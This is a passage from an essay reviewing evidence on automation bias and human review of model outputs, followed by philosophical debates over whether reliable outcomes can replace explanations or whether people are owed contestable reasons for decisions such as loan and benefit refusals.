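People may also fail to catch mistakes because they stop looking. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the correct answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters either no model or one that was 75%, 85% or 100% accurate, and described the model's quality to those who got one. The recommendations came without explanations.

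| Model | Model's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% |
| Better | 85% | 74% |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% |

This experiment doesn't clearly show that recruiters did worse with the better model, though accounts of it often say so. When decisions are counted simply as right or wrong, the two groups differ by one point, which is well within chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker model scored higher on a measure that also counted their confidence, but that difference was at the edge of statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06). The evidence about attention is stronger. Recruiters without a model spent 20 seconds on each application. Those with the better model took no longer, while those with the weaker model took about ten seconds more.

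Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the main result would replicate. Recruiters read that the better model had performed "very well" and the weaker one "well", and Collins suspects that this wording had more effect than the accuracy figures. An experiment by Yin and colleagues, cited by Buijsman, partly supports this suspicion. People agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

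Collins also concludes from the table that, for a simple prediction task, a firm that cares only about accuracy should remove the recruiters, because they turned recommendations that were 85% accurate into decisions that were 74% accurate. This argument depends on knowing that the model is 85% accurate on the firm's own applicants. It also assumes that the model's accuracy won't change unnoticed.

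### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the effort of checking a model's answer against the benefit of catching a mistake. In many experiments, reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation gives people little reason to check. If this is right, explanations should reduce overreliance when a task is hard and the explanation is easy to verify.

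In one experiment, participants had to choose the true exit of a maze from four options, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path from the start to the recommended exit. When the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", were hard work to follow and worked no better than no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. Participants also caught more mistakes when a correct answer earned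 50 cents rather than one cent.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) found a similar benefit in two other tasks. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced overreliance the most. Partial explanations, which left people some of the work, also reduced it compared with no explanation.

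In maze, shortest-path and spelling tasks, an explanation lets people check the answer itself, for instance by seeing whether a path crosses a wall. Explanations in lending and bail decisions don't allow this. A list of features that raised a loan applicant's risk score shows at most how the model reached the score, and a reviewer can't use it to check whether she will repay. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) used deceptive hotel reviews in its experiment partly because explanations in that task offer no verifiable proof of the right answer. The maze results are good evidence that explanations can work, but they apply most directly to decisions in which a reviewer can check the grounds. For example, a caseworker could look up whether an applicant really has the undeclared bank account that led to a flag.

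Organisations can also make people think before they accept advice, for instance by making them wait for it. Experiments found that such methods, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, reduce overreliance. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also lead people to reject more correct advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that the benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The staff who most need this method may therefore improve the least.

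Explanations may also help people stay alert. Buijsman describes an experiment by Spatola in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. People who received bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after its accuracy dropped. This matters for drift because a reviewer who has stopped checking won't notice when a model gets worse.

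### What the evidence supports

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest meta-analysis, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Whether the AI explained its output made no significant difference.

Later experiments have mostly used language models, which explain themselves in fluent prose, and the pattern is similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers presented the advice. But people overruled wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made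 people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In that experiment, citations of sources and visible contradictions within wrong explanations reduced overreliance. The paper also summarises a 400-person study of disclaimers, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

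Buijsman prefers to interpret these results as showing that current methods do not give people any real understanding of the model, rather than that explanations do not help people catch mistakes. In several experiments, people who received feature scores or counterfactuals were no better at predicting what the model would do next. If they had not understood the model, the experiments show little about whether understanding it would help people catch its mistakes.

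This defence works against studies of saliency maps and feature scores, which may not be faithful to the model, but not against the apartment experiments. People who saw the two-feature model understood it better by Buijsman's own test, since they could predict its outputs, but they were no better at correcting its largest mistake. The handwritten explanations in the law school questions were also clear, and they did not help.

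Vasconcelos and colleagues' account fits more of the evidence. To catch a mistake, a person needs a way to find the right answer, and an explanation helps if it makes that easier. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers modest support. People who used the evidence behind an answer reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. These are correlations, and they may arise because cautious people prefer to look at evidence.

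Most of these experiments last less than an hour and involve people with no experience of the model. A loan officer who used the same model for years might learn where its explanations go wrong. This remains an open question that short experiments cannot settle.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to review the decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, as the research on automation bias suggests. He also argued that the requirement can legitimise faulty systems. An agency can defend a doubtful model by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong, so that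 the vendor and the managers who chose the model avoid responsibility.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts a model, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence.

One reply is that reviewers do more than catch statistical errors. They can listen to an applicant, add a fact missing from the file, or decline to apply a rule where it makes no sense. Experiments in which everyone sees the same review or the same apartment do not measure these abilities. Buijsman adds that the problem may be the role rather than the person, and recommends using models to support people who reach their own decisions, instead of asking people to approve or reject a model's output. The beer review experiment also shows that, under good conditions, a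 person reviewing a model's output can do better than either the person or the model alone.

These replies weaken the claim that people cannot oversee models, but they don't undermine Green's proposal, because an agency can test whether a particular form of review works. It could give caseworkers old applications whose correct answers it knows, half with explanations and half without, and count how many of the model's mistakes they overrule in each group. Distinguishing a catch rate of 40% from one of 60% takes about 94 mistaken outputs per group, by the formula used earlier for comparing two rates. If the model is right 85% of the time, that means about 630 applications per group. The agency could use fewer by adding mistakes, but caseworkers might then become more suspicious than usual.

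## The argument that reliable outcomes make explanations unnecessary

If an agency's own tests show that explanations do not help its caseworkers catch a model's mistakes, it may wonder why it should provide them at all. Several philosophers argue that good results are enough. Put together from their different versions, the argument runs as follows:

1. People may rely on a procedure that gives good enough results.
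2. Tests can show that a procedure gives such results without anyone explaining how it works.
3. Requiring explanations can push organisations towards less accurate models, which harms people.
4. Therefore, nobody should make explanation a general condition for using a model.

"Results" may refer to a model's outputs, the decisions people make with them, or what happens to the people affected. Outputs are the easiest to test, but good outputs do not guarantee good decisions.

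### London on unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London made the medical version of the argument in 2019. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, quotes his main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. London argues that doctors should choose both treatments and algorithms based on whether trials show that they work.

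London adds that plausible explanations have sometimes hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later refuted this theory. London argues that where medicine knows little about causes, preferring an explainable model to a more accurate one leaves some patients undiagnosed and exposes others to unnecessary tests. But London also says hospitals should use a model only for the specific task on which tests have shown it to be accurate, compare it with standard care in trials, and check it again as circumstances change.

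Buijsman objects that a drug is a poor comparison for a model, because doctors make decisions about drugs, whereas a model helps to make the decision. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it helped patients with similar symptoms. Defenders of London's view could reply that she can cite a trial of the model in the same way. The trial would be a good reason to consult the model, but it would be the same reason for every patient and would not show whether the model is wrong about a particular patient.

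In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend a newer version of this argument. They argue that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. When a model allocates donated organs, for example, they want to know whether the resulting pattern of allocation is morally satisfactory. To show that understanding does not guarantee trust, they imagine a simple and otherwise fair allocation rule that penalises patients who drive red sports cars. But the example also shows why it is useful to read the rule, because an auditor comparing outcomes would probably never think to sort patients by car.

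### Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is a theory in philosophy on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. In their example, hospital staff use a black box called dose-AI to calculate doses of chemotherapy. The staff are justified in trusting a dose because dose-AI gives trustworthy results most of the time. Formally, the theory holds that

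P(next results are trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy | unreliable process that was right by luck)

The inequality shows why a reliable process is preferable to a lucky one, but not how reliable a process must be before it is used on patients.

Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. The first combines verification, which compares a system's results with known solutions, and validation, which compares them with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of something such as a poor simplification. The third is a record of past successes and failures, and the fourth is expert judgement. Durán (2025) extends the theory from simulations to a wider range of algorithms.

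They also argue that explanation tools lead to a regress. Suppose a doctor doubts a black box and receives a heatmap showing which parts of a scan mattered. She needs a reason to believe that the heatmap describes the black box correctly. If only another explanation could supply that reason, that explanation would need one too, and so on. Buijsman replies that some tools correctly describe at least part of a model's behaviour, so the regress does not have to start. For example, anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual explanation by running the altered record through it. Explanations therefore need evidence of their own, but the regress argument does not show that such evidence is unobtainable.

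Durán and Jongsma's position is more moderate than their title suggests. They accept transparency as a further sign of reliability, and hold that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they add that doctors should at least be able to judge whether a system's outputs are reasonable.

Their reliance on experts also limits how opaque a system can be. In a 2026 paper, Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on an accuracy test, but a computational reliabilist would still reject it because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality. The experts can object only because they know the system uses faces. They could not object to a pneumonia model treating asthma as a sign of low risk unless they knew that it did.

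### Krishnan on other ways to reach the same ends

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan treats interpretability as a means to other ends and asks whether people could reach those ends without it. Buijsman's 2023 chapter discusses three of these ends.

One purpose of explanations is to justify decisions, and here Krishnan also appeals to reliabilism. Another is to prevent discrimination, which Krishnan argues people can do largely by comparing outcomes between groups and examining the training data. The audit of the American health-care risk score supports this, since the researchers found both the disparity and its cause without explaining any individual score.

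The third is reconciling a model's output with human judgement. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which indicators the person and the model each use. If a doctor and a model rely on different evidence, their agreement should make the doctor more confident. Suppose each is right 80% of the time about a yes-or-no diagnosis, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, the chance they are right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If they use the same evidence and always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 80%.

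The method helps less when the doctor and the system disagree. In the independent case, each is equally likely to be right. Buijsman points out that two people in that position would ask each other for their reasons. The doctor could instead order another test, which is often better evidence than either side's reasons, but not every decision can be checked with another test.

### Robbins on decisions and processes

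Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the duty to explain depends on the decision, not on the person or machine that makes it. A parent expects a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing, because only the hitting harmed anyone. Robbins applies this to software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks only accuracy matters here, since the operator handles the call either way, but acknowledges in a footnote that operators may come to assume a caller's heart is fine whenever the software raises no alert.

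Robbins argues that, even for decisions that do need explaining, an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. But that person, Robbins argues, could write those considerations into an ordinary program with fixed rules and would not need machine learning.

Buijsman rejects the last step, because people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write down rules. Most drivers, for example, can tell whether someone else drives well, but few could specify how to drive. The argument also fails in simpler cases. A lender may know that income and debt are acceptable grounds for a decision without knowing how much weight to give each, and can estimate those weights from data.

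Robbins holds that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation, and gives refusing a loan as an example of such a decision. This position supports the outcome argument in the case of flagging a mole for a biopsy, but counts against it in lending.

### Taylor's route through reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, also recommends looking at outcomes, but for a reason that does not depend on the accuracy of models. Taylor starts from what people want explanations for, such as checking that a decision was fair, detecting wider social harm and keeping control over their own lives. To serve these purposes, an explanation has to identify a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have been different.

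Knowing which factor made a difference to a decision is sometimes not enough to judge whether the decision was fair. Suppose a bank rejects a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The bank may use loan history because it indicates how responsibly people handle credit, or only because it correlates with wealth. The second basis is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. The applicant therefore needs to know why the bank uses loan history, as well as that it made a difference.

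Taylor argues that it may be impossible to identify which factors made a difference to an opaque system's decision, and that the system has no reasons of its own to give. The company that uses the system has reasons, but often keeps them secret. Taylor therefore proposes judging such systems by the effects of their decisions. If a system consistently favours the rich, people have grounds to object even if they don't know how it came to do so.

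The point about reasons is stronger than the one about difference makers, because anyone who can run an opaque model on altered records can find some difference makers. The model's lack of reasons also does not excuse the bank, which chose to use the model and can be asked why. Taylor also does not settle how attention to outcomes would protect people's autonomy. Knowing that 95% of a bank's refusals were correct may help a regulator, but a rejected applicant cannot learn from that figure what to change before applying again.

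### Do accurate models lead to good decisions?

Buijsman's 2026 paper accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, and objects that a model's accuracy is not the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. The formula for joint accuracy shows how large the difference can be. If people follow a share a of a model's correct outputs and overrule a share c of its wrong ones, then

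gain in joint accuracy = gain in model accuracy × (a − c)

If a is 80% and c is 40%, a model that is 10 percentage points more accurate improves decisions by only 4 points. Even this gain assumes that people treat both models alike, but in some experiments they checked less carefully when they believed a model was better.

Defenders of the outcome argument can reply that hospitals should measure decisions and patients' health instead of the model's outputs. London already asks for trials that do this, and Durán and Jongsma describe medical AI as a system made up of people and technology. Buijsman concedes that no objection based on outcomes remains if, despite all the difficulties, decisions made with an opaque system still turn out better than those made with an explainable one. The experiments also give little reason to think that current explanations would solve the problem. The premise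 that people may rely on good results is therefore still defensible, as long as "procedure" includes the people who use the model.

Buijsman also objects that mistakes are harder to contest and correct without explanations. Someone who accepts the facts in a decision but disputes the reasoning has nothing to argue against if there is no account of that reasoning. Developers also need to know why an error occurred to prevent it from happening again. The cause is sometimes easy to guess, as when Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which has a similar shape and colour. Subtler errors may leave no such clue, so a system that starts out more accurate could improve more slowly than one whose errors people can trace.

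But patterns in the outcomes can also reveal subtle errors, as they did in the audit of the health-care risk score. The researchers there also needed to know which label the manufacturer had used, so the case supports disclosure more than explanation. Buijsman also admits that the hope of targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can often do little except retrain a model on different data.

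### Can tests establish reliability?

#### From one place to another

A model that is reliable in one hospital may not be reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Robbins mentions software that was better than dermatologists at recognising malignant moles but performed poorly on dark skin.

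Reliability may not carry over between similar tasks either. Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. Those who used the language model GPT-4 did 40% better than a control group at developing product ideas, but 23% worse at solving a business problem for which the model lacked some of the context.

Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, identifies two ways in which opacity causes trouble in medicine, one of which is that it can make it harder to ensure that a model will work elsewhere. Explanations can sometimes give early warning of this problem. A doctor who reads the asthma rule in the pneumonia model can predict that it will be dangerous in a hospital that treats asthma patients less aggressively.

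The best reply is to test the model again wherever a hospital wants to use it. The doctor's prediction is only a suspicion until someone checks it, and a model with no suspicious features may also fail. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Vallor and Wu, 2020) likewise warns that anyone who trusts a model for its reliability has to watch for drift. Retesting works well in a large hospital that soon learns who was ill. In a small hospital, or where it takes years to learn this, many patients will have been treated before the results are in, and inspecting the model may be the only check available at the start.

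#### Rare failures

Some failures are too rare for tests to find. If a model fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n random test cases include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, n has to be about 3 / p. Detecting a fatal error that occurs once in 10,000 patients therefore requires a test on about 30,000 patients. Such a test would find about three failures on average, which may be too few to reveal a pattern.

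Overall accuracy can also hide a complete failure in a small group. If a model is wrong about all 20 patients with a rare disease among 10,000, its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Buijsman argues in a 2023 chapter that an explanation could help a doctor judge whether to trust the output in such an unusual case. Krishnan's approach would be to use software that detects unusual cases, which does not require explaining the model. But Buijsman points out that such software cannot separate the unusual cases a model handles sensibly from those it gets badly wrong.

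A hospital could send all unusual cases to a doctor, as long as there are not too many. It could also cap the dose that a system like dose-AI may recommend, which would prevent the worst overdoses without anyone having to explain the system's recommendations. Defenders of the outcome argument can add that drug trials miss rare side effects too, and that doctors prescribe new drugs anyway while regulators collect reports of harm. Explanations don't guarantee that a fault will be found either, since a reader has to come across it and recognise it. Still, reading a model and testing it can miss different faults. A doctor who reads the model can notice an absurd rule about a rare disease even if no patient in the test had it, which is a good reason to do both where the model can be read.

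### Does explanation cost accuracy?

Rudin disputes that people must generally give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. Buijsman (2026) cites several studies that looked for a clear trade-off and did not find one. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, adds that even a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. The formula for joint accuracy shows one reason. With the figures above, choosing a readable model that is 3 points less accurate would lower the accuracy of decisions by only 1.2 points. That loss would disappear if being able to read the model led people to follow its correct outputs slightly more often.

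An organisation can also meet a duty to explain without using a simpler model, by adding post-hoc explanations, if it accepts the risk that they are unfaithful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the accuracy of doctors working with AI and help them justify their decisions. The improvement in accuracy has been hard to find in experiments that compare a model's advice with and without explanations.

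In reply, defenders of the outcome argument need only show that explanation sometimes reduces accuracy, since their premise is no stronger than that. Babic and colleagues point out that readable models are hard to build for text and images, and that no simple model may perform as well as a complex one for some tasks. If so, banning opaque models everywhere would harm some patients for the sake of explanations that might not help them. The argument is therefore convincing against a blanket requirement, but it gives a lender with 15 meaningful features and an equally accurate readable model no reason to prefer the opaque one.

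### Explaining the decision instead of the model

Buijsman's 2026 paper proposes a way to keep opaque models while limiting what organisations use them for. People must be able to explain the decision, though not the model. Organisations should therefore avoid arrangements in which the model's output is more or less the decision and a person only approves or rejects it. An insurer, for example, could let a model approve claims automatically and send all the others to employees, who would assess them without AI. Anyone whose claim was rejected could then get an explanation from the person who rejected it.

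Buijsman's clearest hospital example is a system for suspected sepsis, built by Zhang and colleagues. It lists possible diagnoses and suggests which further tests would most reduce the uncertainty, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor orders the tests, interprets the results and makes the diagnosis. If the patient's family asks why the doctor started treatment, she can point to results that any other doctor could review, and it makes no difference that nobody knows why the system suggested those tests. A poor suggestion will often lead to nothing worse than an unnecessary test.

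The arrangement protects less well against omissions. If the system fails to suggest an important test and the doctor does not think of it herself, no result will reveal the mistake. Buijsman therefore assumes that doctors remain skilled at deciding which tests a patient needs.

Durán and Jongsma describe a case that is harder for the proposal to handle. An algorithm detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of late-onset sepsis before any symptoms appear. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would consider it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection.

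The choice depends on three quantities. Let p be the baby's risk, B the benefit of early treatment to a baby who would develop the infection, and C the harm of antibiotics to one who would not. Early treatment is better on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

A doctor who thinks the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm should treat at any risk above 10%, while one who thinks it is three times the harm should treat only above 25%. If the algorithm puts a baby's risk at 15%, the first doctor will treat and the second will wait. Each can explain to the parents how she weighed the benefit against the harm, but neither can explain why the baby's risk is 15% and not 5%, at which both would have waited.

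The hospital could follow Buijsman's proposal by using the alert to order blood tests instead of antibiotics. That would restore a full explanation if the results came back in time. If they usually came too late, and a trial showed that babies did better when doctors treated them based on the alert alone, Buijsman's concession would apply, and there would be no objection based on outcomes to treating them. The doctor could then tell the parents how often such alerts had been correct in that hospital, but not what about their baby had triggered this one.

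## The argument that people are owed reasons they can contest

Suppose two offices, East and West, handle applications for the same housing benefit. They make identical decisions, and each refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them by mistake. East tells each person which facts and rule led to the refusal, while West sends only the result.

The most obvious advantage of East's letters is that they expose mistakes. If a letter gives an applicant's income as €2,100 a month and the limit as €1,800, a woman who earns €1,500 knows the office has her income wrong and can send in her payslips. At West she would not find out. But people who care only about outcomes can count this in East's favour too, because successful appeals would leave East with fewer mistakes.

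To see whether reasons matter apart from their results, suppose West has independent staff recheck every refusal and correct the same mistakes that East's appeals do. Arguments from autonomy, legitimate power and self-advocacy all imply that West's applicants would still lack something important.

### Planning around a decision

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, starts from autonomy, a person's ability to shape her life according to her own goals:

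1. To shape her life, a person needs to know how her actions will affect the decisions that could change it.
2. Knowing this means grasping what causes those decisions, and so which changes to her application would change the result.
3. A system is opaque to her to the extent that she cannot grasp this.
4. Opaque systems that make life-changing decisions therefore undermine her autonomy, however accurate and fair they are.

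Vaassen imagines that all applications for government jobs go through an algorithm called GOV-1. It selects candidates at least as well as any committee or rival program, and anyone it rejects can ask for a review by another system. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to aim for high grades or spend a year abroad. Similarly, a tenant applying in West cannot find out whether she would lose the benefit by taking extra shifts.

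One objection is that human decision-makers are opaque too. People rely on judges and committees without knowing how their brains work, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. A hiring committee might sincerely say that it rejected an applicant for weak references when the cause was its members' unconscious bias against foreign-sounding names. If East's letters gave reasons like this, its applicants would be worse off than West's in one respect, because they would plan around false reasons.

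Vaassen's argument can accommodate this objection because it applies to people as well as algorithms. It holds that people are owed reliable information about which changes in an application would change the result, and a committee's sincere but mistaken account does not provide that. The objection is therefore a reason to check human explanations and does not excuse opaque algorithms. The argument also demands little, since people can have this information without seeing the system's inner workings.

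The argument gives a reason against opacity but does not show that this reason always outweighs other considerations. Lara Sánchez (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, accepts that opacity erodes autonomy in principle, but argues that a lack of explanations can sometimes be justified.

### Checking that power is legitimate

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* is about "Automatic Authorities", automated systems that states and companies use to exercise power over people. These systems determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Lazar argues that new forms of power are permissible only if those who hold them follow legitimate procedures and have the proper authority. Both conditions protect individual liberty, equal relations between people and collective self-determination.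 When power governs people, reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to tell that the power meets these conditions. They can tell only if the powerful can explain their decisions, so Lazar concludes that at least some duties to explain are democratic duties.

On this view, West fails the whole community, because nobody outside the office can tell whether its refusals rest on criteria it is allowed to use. Its error rate does not settle this, because Svea Ekonomi could have predicted defaults accurately and still have had no right to count an applicant's mother tongue against him.

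But disclosure about the whole system might meet this duty. West could publish its rule and let auditors confirm that it applies the rule to everyone, without explaining any individual refusal. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) describes an Australian case in which general disclosure worked. To detect overpaid benefits, the government's algorithm averaged each person's yearly income over the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months and nothing afterwards would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no income and was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without an explanation of their own notices.

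This objection largely defeats the use of Lazar's argument to support individual explanations. A published rule would also give Vaassen's job applicants much of what they need, since they have to plan before they apply. But disclosure worked in Australia because the rule was a simple division and people knew when they had earned their money. If a model uses hundreds of features, someone who is refused will not learn from the published model which facts led to her refusal, or whether the office had them right.

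### Speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh's argument covers this gap. It rests on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in an institution's rules, planning their lives around those rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. On the account of rights Vredenburgh uses, a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only tolerable burdens.

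The interest is weighty because people cannot avoid institutions such as welfare offices and the labour market, where others have power over them and know rules that they do not. Vredenburgh argues that such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can advocate for themselves within them. Opacity in an algorithm or a bureaucracy threatens that ability.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to show that explanations protect this interest better than the alternatives. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. Behm had bipolar disorder, and learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness without an explanation would not be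 enough for most people in Behm's position, because they do not have a lawyer for a father. Unless they know why an employer considers a test relevant to the job, they are unlikely to see that the reason is bad.

The condition about cost is harder to meet. Simple explanations cost little but may leave out what a person needs, while detailed, personal ones may be too expensive to produce and too complicated to use. Vredenburgh proposes that organisations explain their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts, such as caseworkers. These experts can explain that a notice citing only "failure to cooperate" refers to a missing signature, and can notice patterns across many cases. When an institution imposes serious harms or grants entitlements, the right to an explanation rules out procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with them.

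Some critics still consider the burden too great or misplaced. Taylor doubts that explanations of opaque systems would serve the purposes behind such a right. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to MINT's summary of their work, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*.

Vredenburgh answers the worry about cost by pointing to existing duties, such as British guidance that employers should record their reasons for disciplining staff. These duties are better evidence about human decisions than about complex models. Vredenburgh accepts that a general description of a complex model may be partly wrong. Someone who relies on such a description may challenge a refusal on the wrong grounds.

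### Changing the next decision or overturning this one

Even if organisations owe people explanations, the kinds now available may not give those people what they need. An explanation can help someone understand a decision, get a different one next time (which researchers call recourse), or contest the decision by showing that it was wrong.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a lender that tells an applicant it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. This helps with recourse because it gives her a target, but recourse takes the refusal for granted. The lender's statement could be true whether she would have defaulted or repaid every instalment, so it gives her no reason to think the lender misjudged her.

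The two aims also require different facts. A person seeking recourse needs to know about features she can change, such as her savings, but to show discrimination she may need to know about features she cannot change, such as her race or age.

A counterfactual can expose a mistake by luck. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. Suppose she pays $1,500 a month towards her debts and earns $5,000, a ratio of 30%, but the bank has recorded her income as $3,000, which makes the ratio 50%. She will realise something is wrong if the bank says it would have approved a ratio below 40%, but not if it says a larger deposit would have been enough, which may be equally true. Showing her the bank's record would reveal the error more reliably.

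### A loan refused for being too small

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) define when a decision is open to challenge. They write Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, x for the true facts about her and x′ for the facts on record. The true probability of repayment for people with facts x is p(x), the model's estimate is m, and the lender's threshold is t.

| Decision | The lender approves if |
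|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Y = 1 |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > t |
| Actual | m(x′) > t |

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Suppose a lender's threshold is a 50% chance of repayment, and 40% of people with the same facts as a loan applicant repay. If she would have repaid, refusing her is normatively contestable, but it is not epistemically contestable because 40% is below the threshold. Both standards come from the lender's own aims, so the lender cannot dismiss them as someone else's values. The framework deliberately sets aside ethical objections to those aims.

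To test what explanations can show, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records. One applicant was refused a loan of 1,344, but the model would have approved 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, meaning that a larger request improved the applicant's chances. Borrowing more should hardly make someone a safer borrower, so this looks like a strong case against the refusal.

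Their first theorem shows why the applicant's objection is weaker than it looks. If the two requests are so similar that the correct decision is the same for both, the model must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake may have been approving 1,382 rather than refusing 1,344. The applicant has shown only that the model makes an error somewhere near this case, as most models do.

A second theorem covers cases where LIME gives a feature a negative weight, although a higher value of that feature never lowers the true chance of repayment. If LIME fits the model closely enough, some of the model's probabilities nearby must be wrong, but every decision may still be right. In the paper's counterexample, the true probability is 60% and rises with the feature, while the model's estimate is 80% and falls. Both are above the 50% threshold, so approval is correct.

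The third theorem concerns Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision. If the conditions for refusal overlap enough with facts that ought to guarantee approval, some nearby decision is wrong, but again it is not necessarily the decision about this applicant.

The decision tree was a poor model. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. The researchers also picked the applicant who was closest to approval. The example shows that such a refusal is possible, but not how often lenders' models produce one.

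### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify overturning a decision: evidence that the data were wrong, that equally good models disagree, or that the model did not use relevant facts. The same applicant can illustrate all three, with some invented details.

Suppose the lender's record lists her as unemployed, but she can prove she has a job. With limited what-if access, she could run the model on a few altered records she chooses. If the model approves the corrected record, the refusal is epistemically contestable, provided the model decides correctly when given the right facts. The lender could deny this only by questioning the model it relies on. This is the clearest ground for a reversal, and to establish it she needs access to the record and the model, but no explanation of how the model works.

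Now suppose that her record is correct, and the lender trains 100 models on the same data. It varies only details such as the random numbers used in training, and all the models predict about equally well. Of these, 35 approve her and 65 refuse. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that

P(a randomly drawn model is wrong about her) ≥ min(P(approve), P(refuse)).

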